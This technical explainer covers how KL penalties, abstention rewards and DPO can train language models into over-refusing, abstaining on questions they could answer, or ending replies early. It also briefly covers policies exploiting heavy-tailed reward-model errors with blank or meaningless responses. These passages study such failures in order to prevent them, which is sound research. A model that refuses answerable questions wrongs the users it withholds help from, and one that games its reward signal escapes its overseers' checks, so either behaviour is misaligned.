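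A KL estimator that is correct on average can still produce the wrong update. When the policy changes, the estimate for each sample changes, and so does the chance of drawing that sample. Code that puts the penalty in the loss accounts for only the first effect, and code that subtracts it from the reward accounts for only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct update on average, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

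The table below shows the penalty's average push against refusing in the one-token example, per unit of β, alongside what Shah and colleagues saw in training. A negative number means the penalty encourages refusals.

| Estimator and position | Push at 50% refusals | Push at 99.8% refusals | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.97 | 0.02 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
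| K3 in the reward | 0.49 | −0.96 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.48 | 0.98 | Stable |

K3 works badly as a penalty in the reward because it is very large for a response that the policy gives much less often than the reference does. When the policy refuses 99.8% of the time, the penalty is about 483 times β for an answer and only 3 times β for a refusal. In this example, the penalty is larger for answering than for refusing once the refusal rate passes about 82%.

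GRPO popularised the use of K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its average update resembles the one for KL(reference || policy), token by token, so someone who uses GRPO may not be applying the KL direction they intended. K3's strong push when 99.8% of responses are non-answers is also less reliable than its size suggests, because nearly all of it comes from the one response in 500 that is an answer, and 98% of groups of eight would contain no answer.

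Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the reward gave the best results of the four. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science tests for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct update on average, and in a shorter experiment this did better than K3 in the loss alone.

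These experiments measured accuracy, not refusals or empty turns, so they don't show that the estimator caused any model to stop responding. But neither K3 in the reward nor K1 in the loss has an evident advantage, and a developer can check the configuration file to make sure neither is in use. The training libraries veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all support K1 in the reward.

The estimators lose this guarantee when the responses come from an older version of the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which uses the penalty to assign credit to individual tokens, also favours K1 because the method needs a signal that can be negative, and K3 is never negative.

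### Choosing β

The formula for the best policy also gives the smallest β that keeps refusals below a chosen rate. If the reference model refuses a fraction ε of harmless prompts, refusing earns g more than answering, and the developer will tolerate a refusal rate of t, then:

β ≥ g / [ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(ε/(1 − ε))]

With ε = 2%, g = 0.2 and t = 5%, β must be at least 0.21. A developer can estimate g before training by sampling refusals and answers to the same prompts and scoring both. A separate estimate for hard prompts is useful, because refusals are most likely to score higher than answers there.

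A larger β also holds back useful changes. A new skill that the reference model shows 2% of the time and earns 0.2 more reward would also stop at 5%, because the penalty applies equally to good and bad departures from the reference model. If the skill earns 1 more, it reaches 70% at the same β. Increasing the reward for completed work therefore lets a developer use a stronger penalty while losing less learning. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on settings such as β, so a developer should treat the formula as a starting point and test several values.

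GRPO complicates the choice because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If seven answers in a group of eight earn the same reward and the eighth, a refusal, earns slightly more, the refusal's advantage is 2.65 whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.002. The division doesn't rescale a penalty that is in the loss, so shrinking the reward gap doesn't make that penalty relatively stronger. The refusal rates calculated above assume that the code omits this division.

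Some training code adjusts β automatically, raising it when the measured divergence is above a target and lowering it when the divergence is below. This saves the developer from guessing how large the rewards will be, but the target can be set too high. Total refusal in the example produces a divergence of 3.9 nats, so a controller with a target of 6 would keep lowering β throughout the collapse. Narrower refusals are even harder to catch because the divergence is averaged over prompts. If a model refuses everything on one topic that covers a tenth of the prompts, the average rises by only 0.39 nats. With a fixed β, the best policy is predictable if the rewards stay the same. The developer needs to track the refusal rate directly with either method.

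### Resetting the reference and stopping early

During a long run, a developer may replace the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty no longer holds the model near where it started. This allows more learning, but it also makes any drift towards refusing part of the new reference. In the example with β = 0.1, training to the best policy before each reset gives:

| Round of training | Refusal rate at the end |
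|---|---|
| Start | 2% |
| First | 13% |
| Second | 53% |
| Third | 89% |
| Fourth | 98% |

Each round multiplies the odds of refusing by 7.4. Two rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at 0.05. Real runs rarely reach the best policy before a reset, so the drift would usually be slower but in the same direction. Before each reset, a developer should compare the policy's refusal and empty-turn rates with those of the original model, because comparing them with the latest reference would not show a gradual rise.

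Early stopping limits drift without a penalty. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(policy || reference) during training, as Korbak and colleagues note. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence, so late in a run the policy drifts a lot for little extra reward. But total divergence can be small even when the policy has collapsed on a few prompts. Instead of stopping at a fixed KL value, a developer can choose the last checkpoint that passes a coverage test.

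### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far assume a bounded reward gap, but a reward model's scores may have no upper limit, and a few responses may get very high scores by mistake. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can raise its average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence.

Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of an error larger than s is 1/s². A policy can gain at least 1 in average reward by putting 1% of its probability on responses with errors above 100, which adds about 0.04 nats of KL divergence. Putting 0.01% on responses with errors above 10,000 gives the same gain but adds only about 0.0008 nats. The added divergence approaches zero as the errors get larger, so for any fixed β, the gain exceeds the penalty once the errors are large enough. The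 responses with huge scores could be blank or long and meaningless. Capping the reward limits the gain, though a capped reward can still favour the wrong response. Rewards of 1 and 0 from a program that checks answers are already bounded.

### The dispute over dropping the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models stopped using the penalty in 2025. *DAPO*, a recipe for training on mathematics problems, leaves it out so that the model can explore further from its starting point and training doesn't require a second model in memory. The experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support this. When the responses came from the current policy, lower values of β gave higher accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best.

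The results changed when training was asynchronous, meaning that responses were generated with older weights while the model kept updating. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way at three levels of delay. Training without a penalty became unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, both at β = 0.005, kept it stable. This exception is important because large training runs often use asynchronous updates to save time. Shah and colleagues also cite Bartoldson and colleagues, who had found that regularly resetting the reference model closes the gap between training with and without the penalty.

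Others have kept the penalty but changed how it works. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses it to assign credit to individual tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues, cited by Shah and colleagues, ignore it on critical tokens to encourage exploration. If an assistant is prone to non-response, a developer using this second method should still apply the penalty to tokens that open a refusal or end a reply, because removing it there would lose the little protection it gives.

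GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the optimal policy under the training objective itself lacks variety, so better optimisation won't fix the problem. When β is small, tiny differences in reward produce large differences in probability. When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model, whatever β is, so a rare correct answer stays rarer than a common one.

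In their simplest experiment, they asked a 3-billion-parameter model to print 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model printing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The best policy would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, training must have increased the imbalance. Rewarding refusals and answers equally may therefore not be enough to keep refusals rare.

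Their repair, called MARA, changes the reward of every response that scores above a threshold τ:

new reward = r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Here z is the high-scoring response that is most likely under the reference model. Rarer good responses get a larger bonus, which makes all the good ones equally likely under the best policy. In many MARA runs, the model printed 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, a chat model gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of response when trained with GRPO and between 4.14 and 4.62 with MARA.

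*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its method divides each reward by the outcome's probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

Neither repair corrects a reward that favours refusing. If refusals score above τ, MARA treats them as good responses and gives rare ones a bonus. If a refusal earns 0.7 and an answer 0.5, making probabilities proportional to rewards produces a model that refuses 58% of the time, which is better than always refusing but still far too often.

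The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a program checks the answers, every task is solvable and declining scores no higher than a failed attempt. Most of the evidence for dropping it comes from training of that kind. Dropping it is riskier when the assistant is trained on a learned reward model or on a reward that gives credit for abstaining. In those cases the penalty is worth keeping, at a β that the developer has checked against the measured reward gap.

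## Rewarding "I don't know" without training a model to refuse everything

A developer who wants fewer made-up answers can deduct points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". On any single question, this reward correctly favours answering if the model is likely enough to be right and abstaining if it isn't. Training on it can still produce a model that abstains on everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

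### Why wrong answers should cost something

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages guessing, because a model that doesn't know the answer can only earn a point by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

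Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the main benchmarks' scoring so that it stops penalising models for abstaining when uncertain. They doubt that a few separate tests for made-up answers would be enough, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on all the others. They also point out that a model can avoid every error by always saying "I don't know", so a low error rate alone is not much of an achievement.

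Their recommendation concerns tests, but some developers now use the same kind of scoring as a training reward. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average:

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ). Researchers call this break-even rate Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

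Che and colleagues used λ = 4.5 in their simulation, with an even mix of easy and hard questions. Answering everything in that setup loses about 1.5 points per question. The table compares λ = 4.5 with three other penalties, and its last column gives the share of questions that must be easy for answering everything to break even.

| Penalty λ | Chow's threshold | Average score, easy question (90%) | Average score, hard question (20%) | Easy share needed to break even |
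|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.60 | 43% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 | −2.20 | 79% |
| 4.5 | 82% | 0.45 | −3.40 | 88% |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −7.00 | 100% |

### How hard questions silence easy ones

In a preprint from August 2026, Che and colleagues show how training can miss the best policy for the even mix, which is to answer only the easy questions. They treat the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability p. The model controls p through the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected reward on a question is p · m, and p changes with v at the rate p(1 − p), so the reward pushes v by p(1 − p) · m. Bottman and Oblomkov derived the same factor, p(1 − p), for two competing replies.

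The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL(policy || reference), carries the same factor. If v₀ is the starting model's log-odds of answering, the total push on v is:

p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The next table applies this to a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, with β = 0.01. It treats the even mix as a single question whose m is the average, −1.475. Negative numbers push towards abstaining.

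| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull back from the usual KL penalty | Pull back with the KL arguments reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.369 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | −0.0146 | 0.00065 | 0.0087 |
| 0.01% | −0.00015 | 0.000011 | 0.0088 |

The shared factor multiplies both forces, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The reward outweighs β(v − v₀) because that term grows so slowly. When the model answers one question in 10,000, the term has reached only 0.11, compared with 1.475 for the reward. The shared factor matters more after the collapse, when it has shrunk both forces almost to zero. An easy question worth 0.45 then pushes towards answering with a force of only 0.000045.

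Reversing the arguments to KL(reference || policy) removes the factor. The pull becomes β(p₀ − p), where p₀ is the starting probability of answering, so it stays near 0.0088 even when the model almost never answers. This pull balances the reward when the model answers about 0.6% of questions. With the usual penalty, the two balance in this example only when the probability of answering falls to about 10⁻⁶³. Che and colleagues report about 10⁻¹³ for their fuller model, but at either probability the model practically never answers.

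A moderately larger β doesn't rule out the collapse either. In the example, abstaining on everything has a KL of 2.1 nats and raises the reward by about 1.3 points, so it beats the starting policy at any β below 0.61. Che and colleagues used results from a public leaderboard instead of invented ones, and put the limit at about 0.12 for a model that starts by answering 88% of questions. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β.

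None of this yet explains why the easy questions go silent, since each of them pushes towards answering. If every question had its own gate, the easy gates would open and the hard ones would close. Che and colleagues prove this for a small β, and in their simulation a model with separate gates followed Chow's rule at every point they checked. They find that a collapse needs three conditions together:

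- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal of limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training, so whenever it abstains it gets no information about how its answer would have scored.

The shared signal is the least intuitive of these. In the theoretical model, v = c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that differs between questions, and c₀ is the same for all of them. Training has to make c₁ large to separate easy questions from hard ones. Meanwhile, each hard question pushes c₀ down with a force of 3.4, and each easy one pushes it up with a force of only 0.45. c₀ falls long before the model has learned to use φ, and by then every push is tiny.

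In theory, the model can recover because c₁ keeps growing, but c₁ grows only with the logarithm of training time. In simulations with a weak confidence signal, the model still answered nothing after 10 million steps. When Che and colleagues removed the limit on the signal's range, the model was answering again by about step 10,000 and reached the best possible score. Strengthening the KL penalty by making β 100 times larger made little difference, as mean reward turned positive only about a quarter sooner.

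Average accuracy is often below the threshold on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues note that when the AA-Omniscience leaderboard launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero with λ = 1. The rest were right on at most half of the questions they attempted, even though they could abstain.

### What GRPO does to the penalty

GRPO changes the rule once answers become rare. If a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the answer's reward and leaves only its sign. The advantage is 2.65 for a right answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether λ is 1 or 100.

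The developer's penalty has in effect become 1, which moves the threshold from 0.82 to 0.5. At λ = 4.5, the model should abstain on a question it gets right 70% of the time, because answering loses 0.65 on average. GRPO instead pushes the model to answer it. As answers become more common, groups start to contain several of them, the designed penalty takes effect again, and GRPO pushes the model back towards abstaining. The probability of answering such a question settles at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size, so the group size controls how often the model abstains on these questions, although the developer set λ for that purpose.

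In the even mix, this could stop the collapse partway. With an effective penalty of 1, an easy question pushes the answer rate up in proportion to 0.8 and a hard one pushes it down in proportion to 0.6. The average push becomes slightly positive, so the answer rate would probably stay low instead of falling towards zero. With more hard questions in the mix, it would keep falling.

The DAPO recipe discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones, but this doesn't fix the problem. If the model answers one time in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer, so the model has to generate about 125 groups to produce one that the filter keeps. Che and colleagues prove that for the same number of generated responses, the expected push from the reward is the same with or without the filter. The filter does weaken any KL penalty over those responses, because training applies the penalty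 only once per update.

The GRPO predictions were checked by training only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen language model. Once answers were rare, the push was the same for λ = 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 changed the answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering by a factor of 3.79, against a predicted factor of about 4. The planned comparison with the DAPO filter wasn't possible because too few groups had varied rewards.

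### The collapse in language models

For the main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. In the training set, 80% were questions the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Even after correction for grading mistakes, average accuracy was about 46%, far below the threshold of 82%. The training used a baseline without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the division can't have caused the results.

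Each experiment had a control run with no reward signal from the hard questions. Everything else was the same, including the KL penalty on those questions and the random numbers. The table gives the median probability of answering easy questions.

| Model and training | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full reward (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | Below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
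| 7B, full reward (one run) | 0.555 | Collapsed, then near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps | 1.000 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering 500 easy held-out questions within ten steps. When forced to answer them, it was still nearly always right. The control differed only in the reward signal for hard questions, so that signal must have made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control run at the same step, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

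The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious at the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain, but it collapsed just as fast. It partly recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, as the theory allows. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still tended to abstain on many easy questions. A single run can't show whether the larger model recovered because of its size or by chance. Either way, a developer would rarely keep training a model for 6,000 steps while it answers nothing.

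The evidence for the mechanism is strong in this setting, but the setting is narrow. Both models belong to one family, the questions have short factual answers, and the training mix was designed to produce a collapse. Che and colleagues made the models choose between answering and refusing with their first token, and did not test free-form refusals. Their proofs leave out some common features of training code, such as clipping. The proofs also don't fully cover standard models whose answers and refusals share all their weights, although the experiments do use such models.

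Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics model, which collapsed under a similar reward, gives some independent support.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. When people use the model, the software shows the answer only if c is above Chow's threshold, and otherwise shows "I don't know".

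Training the report requires a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the highest average score for reporting the true probability. They use the Brier score:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, the average score changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c), so it always improves as c moves towards q. This rate has no factor of p(1 − p), because the model always answers. For a question the model gets right 90% of the time, reporting 0.9 scores 0.91 on average and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75.

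A model can raise its Brier score by getting hard questions reliably wrong, so the reward must also include points for a right answer. The table shows the average score of a model that reports its confidence honestly.

| Chance of a right answer | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 2 points for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2.71 |

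With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 20% of the time would score better by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding more than 1 point for each right answer makes higher accuracy worthwhile at every level of accuracy. Che and colleagues used 2 points in their experiments.

They compared the approaches in simulation, using the even mix with λ = 4.5 and three levels of quality for the confidence signal. They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the weights' squared distance from their starting values, which doesn't weaken as answers become rare. The figures show coverage.

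| Quality of the confidence signal | Best possible | Abstaining as an action, KL penalty | Abstaining as an action, weight-distance penalty | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 46.8% | 44.2% |

The weight-distance penalty did about as well as the confidence report when the signal was good. Both penalties limit drift, but only the weight-distance penalty keeps pulling the model back after it has stopped answering. Che and colleagues point out that production systems do not use this penalty, and their language-model experiments don't include it, so a developer would still have to test it.

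In the language models, training the confidence report had the opposite effect to training abstention. Over 8,000 steps, coverage in the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.47 to 0.78–0.81 across three runs, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. With a different optimiser and 3,000 steps, coverage reached only about 0.60. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, coverage ended at 0.98 and accuracy at 0.94.

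The smaller model's reported confidence was still poor. Its average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22, but reporting 0.5 every time would give 0.25. The larger model's error was 0.05. A small added component produced these reports from the model's internal state after the prompt. The method may not work as well if the model states its confidence in words, which Che and colleagues did not test.

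Setting the threshold after training lets a developer serve cautious and adventurous users with the same weights. However, the model must generate an answer to every question, even when the answer will not be shown. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, reduce this wasted computation by deciding partway through an answer whether to continue. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small network on its internal state to estimate, at each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when the estimate falls below a chosen value.

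On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 was right only 16% of the time. When Davidov and colleagues set the method to abstain on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. The method doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model can't learn to stop answering, but a badly chosen threshold can still suppress good answers.

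An independent comparison from October 2026 also favours separating the two jobs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B on factual questions. In the first, reinforcement learning taught the model either to answer or to reply "IDK", under a scoring rule equivalent to λ between 1.5 and 9. In the second, the answering model stayed fixed and a separately trained copy, the selector, judged whether each answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions.

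On the TriviaQA test set, the selector raised coverage to 30.9%, from 20.2% with a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence. The share of shown answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. None of the changes to the reinforcement learning that Terven and colleagues tried gave a consistent gain. The comparison had a different purpose from the collapse experiments and used different data, so it does not replicate them.

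The selector also did badly on a second test set, NQ-Open, where it beat the simple filter but scored lower than a model that never answers. Terven and colleagues had calibrated its confidence only on TriviaQA. A developer who applies a threshold in deployment therefore needs to recalibrate it on questions like those users will ask, or the model may give too many wrong answers even though training never collapsed.

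### Where rewarding abstention has worked

Some developers have rewarded abstention directly without the model collapsing into refusal. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with and without retrieved documents. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the scoring rule with λ = 1. The table shows how the test results changed, with abstention calculated as the remainder after right and wrong answers.

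| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, before | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, after | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without documents, before | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without documents, after | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

Both models still answered questions. The Llama model gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. It abstained 84.5% of the time on questions that almost no method could answer, so its abstentions were well placed. The Qwen model lost nearly a fifth of its right answers, but 74% of the answers it still gave were correct.

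Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. With λ = 1 the threshold is only 50%, and GRPO changes nothing by converting the penalty to 1. They add that curated data or retrieved documents may raise accuracy enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. Where answering everything does lose points, they say, a collapse would show up as a rising reward.

This explanation fits the Llama result better than the Qwen one. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen without documents on a reward that made no allowance for abstaining, it answered almost everything and was right 35.3% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every question with λ = 1 loses about 0.3 points per question. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, always abstaining would have earned more reward than always answering, yet the model trained with this penalty still answered a third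 of the questions and chose them well.

Another of their experiments, which gave the Llama model 0.5 for abstaining instead of 0, supports the same conclusion. GRPO's advantages depend only on differences between rewards, so this is the same as λ = 3, with a threshold of 75%. The model would have been right about 60% of the time if it had answered everything, which is below that threshold, but it abstained on only 33.7% of questions. Perhaps these models could already tell well enough which questions they would get right, so learning to abstain on hard questions had less effect on easy ones. Training may also have ended before a slower collapse became visible. Nobody has run an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

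The same paper also reports a collapse caused by supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning, one of its comparison methods, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, a model that had solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%. Training on examples of abstention can therefore make a model abstain on unrelated tasks, even without a reward for abstaining.

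*Abstain-R1* avoids making abstention a safe choice by using labels. Its training questions come marked as answerable or unanswerable, with about 70% answerable, and the reward depends on the label:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the correct missing information | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

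On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores lowest of all possible replies, so a hard question no longer pushes the model towards abstaining. A model that abstained on everything would average at best 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, while one that answered everything would average at least zero. This reverses the first condition for a collapse, which Che and colleagues don't discuss in connection with this method.

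In *Abstain-R1*, the model said "I don't know" to fewer answerable questions when training penalised it more heavily for doing so. The rate was 18.8% before training, and rose to 36.2% with no penalty, 22.8% with a penalty of 0.5, and 20.4% with the full penalty of 1. Compared with no penalty, the full penalty raised accuracy on answerable questions from 46.1% to 57.2%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised from 82.4% to 68.1%.

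Even with the penalty, teaching the model to abstain made it less accurate on answerable questions. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than the final model, and said "I don't know" to only 0.5% of them. But it abstained on just 4.4% of the unanswerable questions. The method depends on knowing in advance which questions have an answer, so it suits problems with missing information better than obscure facts, where an answer exists but the model may not know it.

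A developer who still wants to reward abstention directly can test for a collapse without a full training run. Before training, they can measure the model's average accuracy on the training questions and compare it with λ/(1 + λ). If the accuracy is lower, they can reduce λ or add easier questions, though with too few hard questions the model gets little practice at abstaining. They can then do a short pilot run and track the probability that the model answers questions it reliably gets right. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, that probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps.

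## Preference training that ends responses too early

A model can learn to stop too early even if nothing in its training rewards stopping. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not reward abstaining, and it trains the model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, not on responses the model writes during training. A model trained this way can still end its replies abruptly, or keep repeating itself past the point where it should stop. The DPO loss allows both because it depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, not on how high either is.

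### What the DPO loss constrains

DPO builds on the expression for the reward under a KL penalty, r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. The method assumes that the probability of someone preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both rewards contain the same β · ln Z, so it cancels, and training minimises:

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −12, and β is 0.1:

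| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Growth of the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −10 | −12 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both responses become less likely | −14 | −30 | 14 | 0.22 |
| The preferred response becomes more likely | −6 | −22 | 14 | 0.22 |

When both responses become less likely, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22, although the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely than before. The loss is just as low when the preferred response becomes more likely, so a developer can't tell from the loss curve which has happened. A larger β limits the drift, since at β = 0.5 the gap has to grow by only 2.8 to reach the same loss, but the preferred response can still become less likely.

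Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to others. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute this to the cancellation of Z, the term that kept the total at one. In their example, a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and trains on a single pair that prefers B to A. If A drops to 0.1 and B to 0.2 (invented figures), the loss improves because A has shrunk proportionally more than B. C rises to 0.7, although it was never in the training data. If C is an empty turn, the model returns a blank reply 70% of the time.

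The KL penalty in the derivation doesn't prevent this in practice. The loss measures drift only on the two responses in each pair, so it misses drift towards any other response.

### Meta's repairs for Llama 3

When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO in 2024, its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a reply or abruptly produced a termination token, which ends a turn or message. Meta linked this to special formatting tokens that appeared in both responses of a pair. It hypothesised that the loss had to make these shared tokens more likely in the preferred response and less likely in the rejected one at the same time.

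The conflict can arise only after the two responses diverge, because until then each token has the same probability in both and cancels out of the gap. The end token comes last, so the text before it nearly always differs between the two responses, but the model may treat both contexts alike.

A short calculation shows how one conflict could cause both symptoms. If a token has probability p, training to make it more likely raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, and training to make it less likely lowers the score by the same amount. DPO weights the two responses in a pair equally. With invented probabilities for the end token:

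| Pair | End token's probability after the preferred response | After the rejected response | Net push on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ends naturally, rejected one ends oddly | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35 |
| Preferred response ends abruptly, rejected one ends naturally | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 |

If the model treats both contexts as similar stopping points, the first pair trains it to keep going and the second trains it to stop sooner. A dataset with many very short preferred responses could therefore make the model end responses early, even if the dataset contained no empty turns.

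Meta masked the formatting tokens, including the termination tokens, in both responses so that they no longer contributed to the DPO loss. It also added a negative log-likelihood term, −ln π(y⁺), with a weight of 0.2. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, and it rises whenever that response becomes less likely. The two changes work well together if the likelihood term includes the end token, because the model then still learns where good responses stop.

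Meta did not report how often the faulty endings occurred, or results from testing either change separately. It also trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the preferred response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. This selection may account for some of the training's stability.

Other developers have copied the recipe. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes masking termination tokens for the same reason and using the same weight of 0.2 on the likelihood term, which it calls crucial for performance. This shows that the recipe works for a second family of models, but it does not show that the conflict over shared tokens is the cause.

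More direct evidence comes from a small experiment on dialogue for autism therapy. Lai, Lai and colleagues (*TD-DPO*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 912 pairs of very short responses that differed by only a few edits. At the point where a reference response ended, the probability of the end-of-sequence token was substantially lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

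DPO had also needlessly changed the probabilities of tokens that both responses shared. Lai and colleagues reduced this by halving the weight of shared tokens in the rejected response and doubling the weight of the tokens that differed. The end-token probability stayed close to its level before DPO, and repetition fell to 0.3%. Replies averaged 7.8 tokens, slightly shorter than before DPO, so a developer worried about early endings would need to check that they were still complete. Reducing the weight of shared tokens almost to zero made the results worse, which is a reason to mask only the special tokens, as Meta did, and not all shared tokens.

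### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name likelihood displacement to a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. (Some search agents trained with GRPO also show likelihood displacement.)

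Earlier explanations were long responses, large datasets and limited model capacity. To test these, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt per run. Each prompt contained a statement, and the response was one token indicating whether the model agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
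|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", as well as other forms of "No" |
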